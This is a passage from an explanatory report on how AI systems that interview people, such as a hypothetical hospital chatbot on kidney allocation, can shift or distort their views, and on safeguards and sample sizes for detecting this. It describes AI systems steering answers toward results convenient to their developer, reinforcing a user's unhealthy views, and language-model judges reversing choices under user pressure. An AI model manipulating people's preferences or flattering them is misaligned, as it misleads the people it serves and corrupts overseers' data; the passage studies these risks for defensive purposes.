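The hospital could ask for people's views before the interview and treat any later change as an error. This protects someone who already has a firm opinion, but also prevents people from learning. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns at the start what its user, Charlie, wants. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy thoughts, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

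Acting on a person's initial view can also change the person. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike living as one. A system that pursues his original ambition will turn him into an unhappy poet who no longer wants to be one.

The standard is least useful for undecided respondents. Someone who has never thought about kidney allocation has no initial view to protect, and a question asked before the interview may create one.

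### Agreement across equivalent wordings

The hospital could accept only views that stay the same when it rewords the question. Ghafouri and colleagues checked this for 281 cases in which the same PluriHarms annotator had rated two prompts with equivalent meanings. The two ratings differed by at most 15 points in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. By this standard, a developer could keep most of the judgments and look more closely at the rest.

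However, somebody has to decide which wordings are equivalent. Pew's two questions about doctors and terminally ill patients described the same proposal, but some respondents may have seen a moral difference between them. The standard also doesn't specify which answer to use when answers change with the wording.

A consistent misunderstanding also passes the test. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who always take "helpful" to mean "informative". Similarly, people answering a hospital's questions might think waiting time starts at diagnosis, while the hospital counts it from the day a patient joined the list. If an earlier leading question has changed someone's view, the new view may also be stable across wordings.

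### Endorsement on later reflection

Another proposal is to accept a change if the person approves of it afterwards. Kanwal and Tran express this as

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's state at the end, and D is how dissatisfied the person is on looking back. The designer sets the limit, ε. This standard allows people to learn, but the person who approves is the one the system has influenced. Carroll and colleagues warn that it gives the system "carte blanche". In Bob's case, a single exposure would be enough, because he would then approve of having seen it.

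People may also endorse answers they never gave. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written replies and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant praised the swapped reply as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

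These texts were unfamiliar and mattered little to the participants, so people might notice changes more often when their own values are at stake. But Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, found similar blindness during a Swedish election campaign. They secretly changed people's answers on political issues so that the answers favored the opposite camp, and people detected no more than 22% of the changes. The procedure also shifted voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change.

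A chatbot's question "So waiting time matters most to you?" is therefore a poor test of whether the person endorses that priority. The hospital would learn more by showing the person the same two patients again after a delay, giving the best arguments on both sides, and asking how confident they are.

### Resemblance to balanced deliberation

Deliberative polls provide an outside standard for judging an AI's influence. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give participants vetted briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups and question experts with competing views, then answer the survey again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes that an AI's influence is more likely to be acceptable if it moves opinions in the same direction as deliberation does.

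The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and the design of AI chatbots. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans used a scale of 0 to 10 to rate proposals on one topic, talked to one of six language models, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

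The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said their views had changed. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals, though some of this was probably ordinary inconsistency. Across the proposals, the average shifts after the AI conversations were significantly associated with the shifts in the deliberative polls. The control group showed no such association, so talking to a chatbot alone does not explain the result.

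The AI conversations did not reproduce every effect of the deliberative polls. The polls narrowed the spread of opinions, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13 points, whereas the AI conversations widened it by about 0.1. This increase was not significantly larger than the control group's. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models' replies may have matched what people wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

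Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the standard has limits. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, all the data come from the United States, and old polls become unreliable as circumstances change. An AI might also have a good reason to move people the other way, for instance if it provides better information. They therefore advise against training models to match the polls, and recommend investigating large differences one by one, especially any that benefit the model's developer.

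A model could also push the wrong way on any one of the 65 proposals, despite the association across all of them. The hospital would probably have to run its own deliberative poll on kidneys. It could then use the poll's result directly, and compare it with the AI's result to decide whether to trust the AI on related questions.

### A limit on the size of the shift

Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting how far a system can move people, whatever the direction. At each time t, the designer compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline:

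Δ(t) = distance between expected preferences with the system and with the baseline

The system is acceptable only if the sum of Δ(t) is at most B and no single Δ(t) exceeds δ_max. B limits the total influence, and δ_max is meant to prevent sudden changes.

The baseline can be an alternative interaction instead of inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, and the hospital could use a balanced interview by a trained person. The designers still have to choose the baseline and the limits, and the rule applies equally to good and bad changes. Group averages can also hide changes in opposite directions, as in the GATE comparison.

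People's own wishes could help set the limits. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, more than opposed anything else. Some wanted to make their own decisions, while others worried about bias but disagreed about its direction.

A limit on the shift is the most practical of these standards for the hospital, because an experiment can measure the shift. Later endorsement and a deliberative poll can then help show whether the shift is an improvement.

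### What each safeguard catches

The hospital needs several safeguards, because each one misses some distortions:

| Safeguard | What it can catch or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of wordings | Effects that differ between the wordings | Bias that all the wordings share |
| A reserve of random questions | Errors from unrepresentative questions or a wrong model | Wording effects and values that no question mentions |
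| Repeated items | Random or unstable answers | Consistent misreadings and lasting changes of view |
| Several independent questioners | The habits of one questioner | Habits they have in common |
| A probability sample of respondents | A system's preference for compliant people | Differences between people who reply and people who don't |
| Published question logs | Skewed follow-ups, missing topics and wrongly sorted answers | Effects on people that the text does not reveal |
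| Separating the system that asks from the one that benefits | The incentive to seek convenient answers | Accidental distortions |

### How many people a wording test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two randomly assigned wordings, at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose the hospital uses a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 2 and wants to detect a shift of 0.35 points, the size of the immigration shift that Austin and colleagues measured. It needs 2 × 7.84 × 4 / 0.1225, or about 510 people per group.

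| Shift to detect | People per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 130 | 260 |
| 0.35 points | 510 | 1,020 |
| 0.2 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.1 points | 6,270 | 12,540 |

With only 100 people per group, the hospital would miss a true shift of 0.35 points about three times out of four.

Differences between groups are harder to detect than an overall effect. If the hospital wants to know whether the wording moves less educated respondents 0.35 points further than others, and the two groups are the same size, it needs about four times as many people as it would to detect an overall effect of 0.35 points.

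Asking everyone the same question before the interview can reduce the number of people needed. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, about 260 people per group are enough. But the earlier question may influence the later answer, so the hospital should leave it out for some respondents.

The hospital can randomly assign people to different versions of the interviewer's instructions and give another group a fixed questionnaire. It cannot simply compare two wordings of a question, because an adaptive interviewer may never use the same sentence twice. To tell whether the interviewer changed people's views or only distorted their answers, the hospital also has to ask everyone the same neutral question later.

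### Keeping some questions random

A system can reserve part of its budget for random questions by mixing two selection rules. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the formula

P(select) = (1 − τ) × P(select under the model's rule) + τ × P(select at random)

Zrnic and Candès combine a model's choices of which people to survey with random choices, and this method also works for choosing questions. The parameter τ sets how much of the selection is random, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They use τ = 0.5 by default when the system updates its model as answers arrive.

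The random share protects against a model that is confident and wrong. Suppose the hospital can ask 100 of 1,000 possible comparisons, so random selection would give each a 10% chance. The model gives one comparison only a 0.1% chance because it predicts the answer with high confidence. If the system asks that question, importance weighting makes the answer count 1,000 times, so one unexpected answer could overturn the estimate. With τ = 0.5, the chance rises to 5.05%, and the answer counts about 20 times.

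Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, used real survey data to estimate the share of Americans who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election. When they trained their model on little data, surveying the people it was most uncertain about gave less accurate estimates than surveying people at random.

The hospital can also use random questions to test a finished model, as long as it has not trained the model on the answers. If the model mispredicts 16% of ordinary comparisons, 1,000 answers are enough to estimate that rate to within two or three percentage points. Like any check on predictions, this test misses wording effects that all the questions share.

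### Repeating questions and changing the questioner

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that repeating every question would be impractical, and suggest repeating a small subset. The hospital could show a few pairs of patients twice, reversing the order of some pairs the second time. This would reveal how often people change their answers, but not why.

Standard accuracy checks are a poor test of the questioner's influence. Wu trained reward models on human comparisons after swapping some of the answers. Swapping 10% reduced one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably overlook. When Wu swapped half the answers, using the model to pick the best of 64 replies worked no better than picking at random, but the model's scores for its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

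Which answers were wrong also mattered. Swapping the answers to the 30% of comparisons that were closest calls nearly destroyed what the models learned, and did much more damage than swapping the clearest 30%. Since active learners often select close calls, the hospital should include plenty of them among its repeated items.

Comparing several questioners can reveal habits peculiar to one, but models from different companies may share habits. Hewitt and colleagues found that their six models had "strikingly similar" effects on opinion, with no significant overall difference. Participants still rated the models quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment, so a different conversational style does not make a questioner independent of the others.

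Suppose every AI questioner shifts the result by 4 percentage points in the same direction and also adds its own error, typically 3 points. Averaging over six questioners reduces the typical individual error to about 1.2 points, but the shared 4-point shift remains. The hospital should therefore include trained human interviewers and a fixed questionnaire in the comparison.

### Respondents, records and incentives

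In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. An AI system can still help choose whom to invite. In Zrnic and Candès's method, the system is more likely to invite people when it is unsure what they think, records each person's chance of selection, and uses those chances to correct the estimate. Like Ding and colleagues, they tested their method only on recorded answers, so a live survey would still have to deal with people who did not reply.

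A question log lets outsiders look for problems the hospital did not anticipate. It should contain the exact wording and order of the questions, the raw answers, the categories assigned to them and the version of the model. It should also list the questions the system considered and the probability of selecting each one, because nobody can reliably reconstruct these later. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the actions a system chooses from the interaction design that people and institutions set, such as how the system frames the options. A log that covers both would help show who was responsible for a distortion. The hospital would have to remove personal details before publishing the log, which may be difficult when people describe their own illnesses.

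The hospital can remove the incentive to steer patients' answers by using one system to collect them and another to rank the patients, and by rewarding the first only for the quality of its questions. It should also finalise the answers before training the second system, which has a similar purpose to counterfactual learning. Two systems from the same developer may still share an incentive to produce a convenient result, so it would be better for an independent organisation to run the interviews.

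The hospital might also use an AI system to review the logs. Wu tested fifteen language models as judges and found that many reversed a choice when a user pressed them to. Among the thirteen models in the main comparison, the median model did so in 91% of trials. The hospital should therefore hide its preferred result from the reviewing system.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Random selection needs more answers than selection by the model's uncertainty to reach the same accuracy. Zrnic and Candès compared the two methods, using the same model's predictions for both. Selecting by uncertainty took about 25% fewer answers to estimate approval of the presidential candidates' messaging, and over 60% fewer to estimate how income varies with age in census data.

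Li, Zrnic and Candès let the data determine how much of the selection is random. They first collect some answers to learn where the model makes errors, then calculate which mix of random selection and the model's choices should give the most precise estimate. They also allow for mistakes in the error estimates, which keeps selection close to random when there is little evidence. In their experiments, the best mix moved towards the model's choices as the initial data grew. They prove that, with enough data and a good estimate of the best mix, the result is at least as precise as using either random selection or the model's choices alone.

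Suppose the hospital can collect 10,000 answers by asking about 1,000 people ten questions each. It could reasonably ask the first 2,000 questions at random and select the other 8,000 with τ = 0.5, giving about 6,000 random and 4,000 chosen questions. If the random answers show that the system predicts its own errors well, the hospital could lower τ to 0.2 for those 8,000, giving about 3,600 random and 6,400 chosen questions overall.

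The table shows roughly how many random answers each plan is worth, assuming the information from both kinds of question can be added together. The bottom row is a made-up case in which the system chooses questions badly.

| Value of one chosen answer | All chosen | 3,600 random, 6,400 chosen | 6,000 random, 4,000 chosen | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 random answers | 25,000 | 19,600 | 16,000 | 10,000 |
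| 1.33 random answers | 13,300 | 12,100 | 11,300 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 random answers | 5,000 | 6,800 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The more cautious mix provides 36% less information in the top row than letting the system choose every question. It provides 15% less in the middle row and 60% more in the bottom row.

The other tests can use the same answers. Hewitt and colleagues assigned the model, the topic and the type of conversation independently, so each participant contributed to several comparisons. The hospital could likewise assign wordings and questioners independently, and its 1,000 respondents would be almost enough to detect a 0.35-point difference both between two wordings and between two questioners. Repeated items leave room for fewer new questions, so the hospital might limit them to one per person, or 10% of the questions.

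Zrnic and Candès measured savings when estimating an approval rate and a link between age and income. The hospital has less reason to trust a system's estimate of its own errors on moral questions, so it should start with the larger random share and reduce it only if the random answers justify a smaller one.
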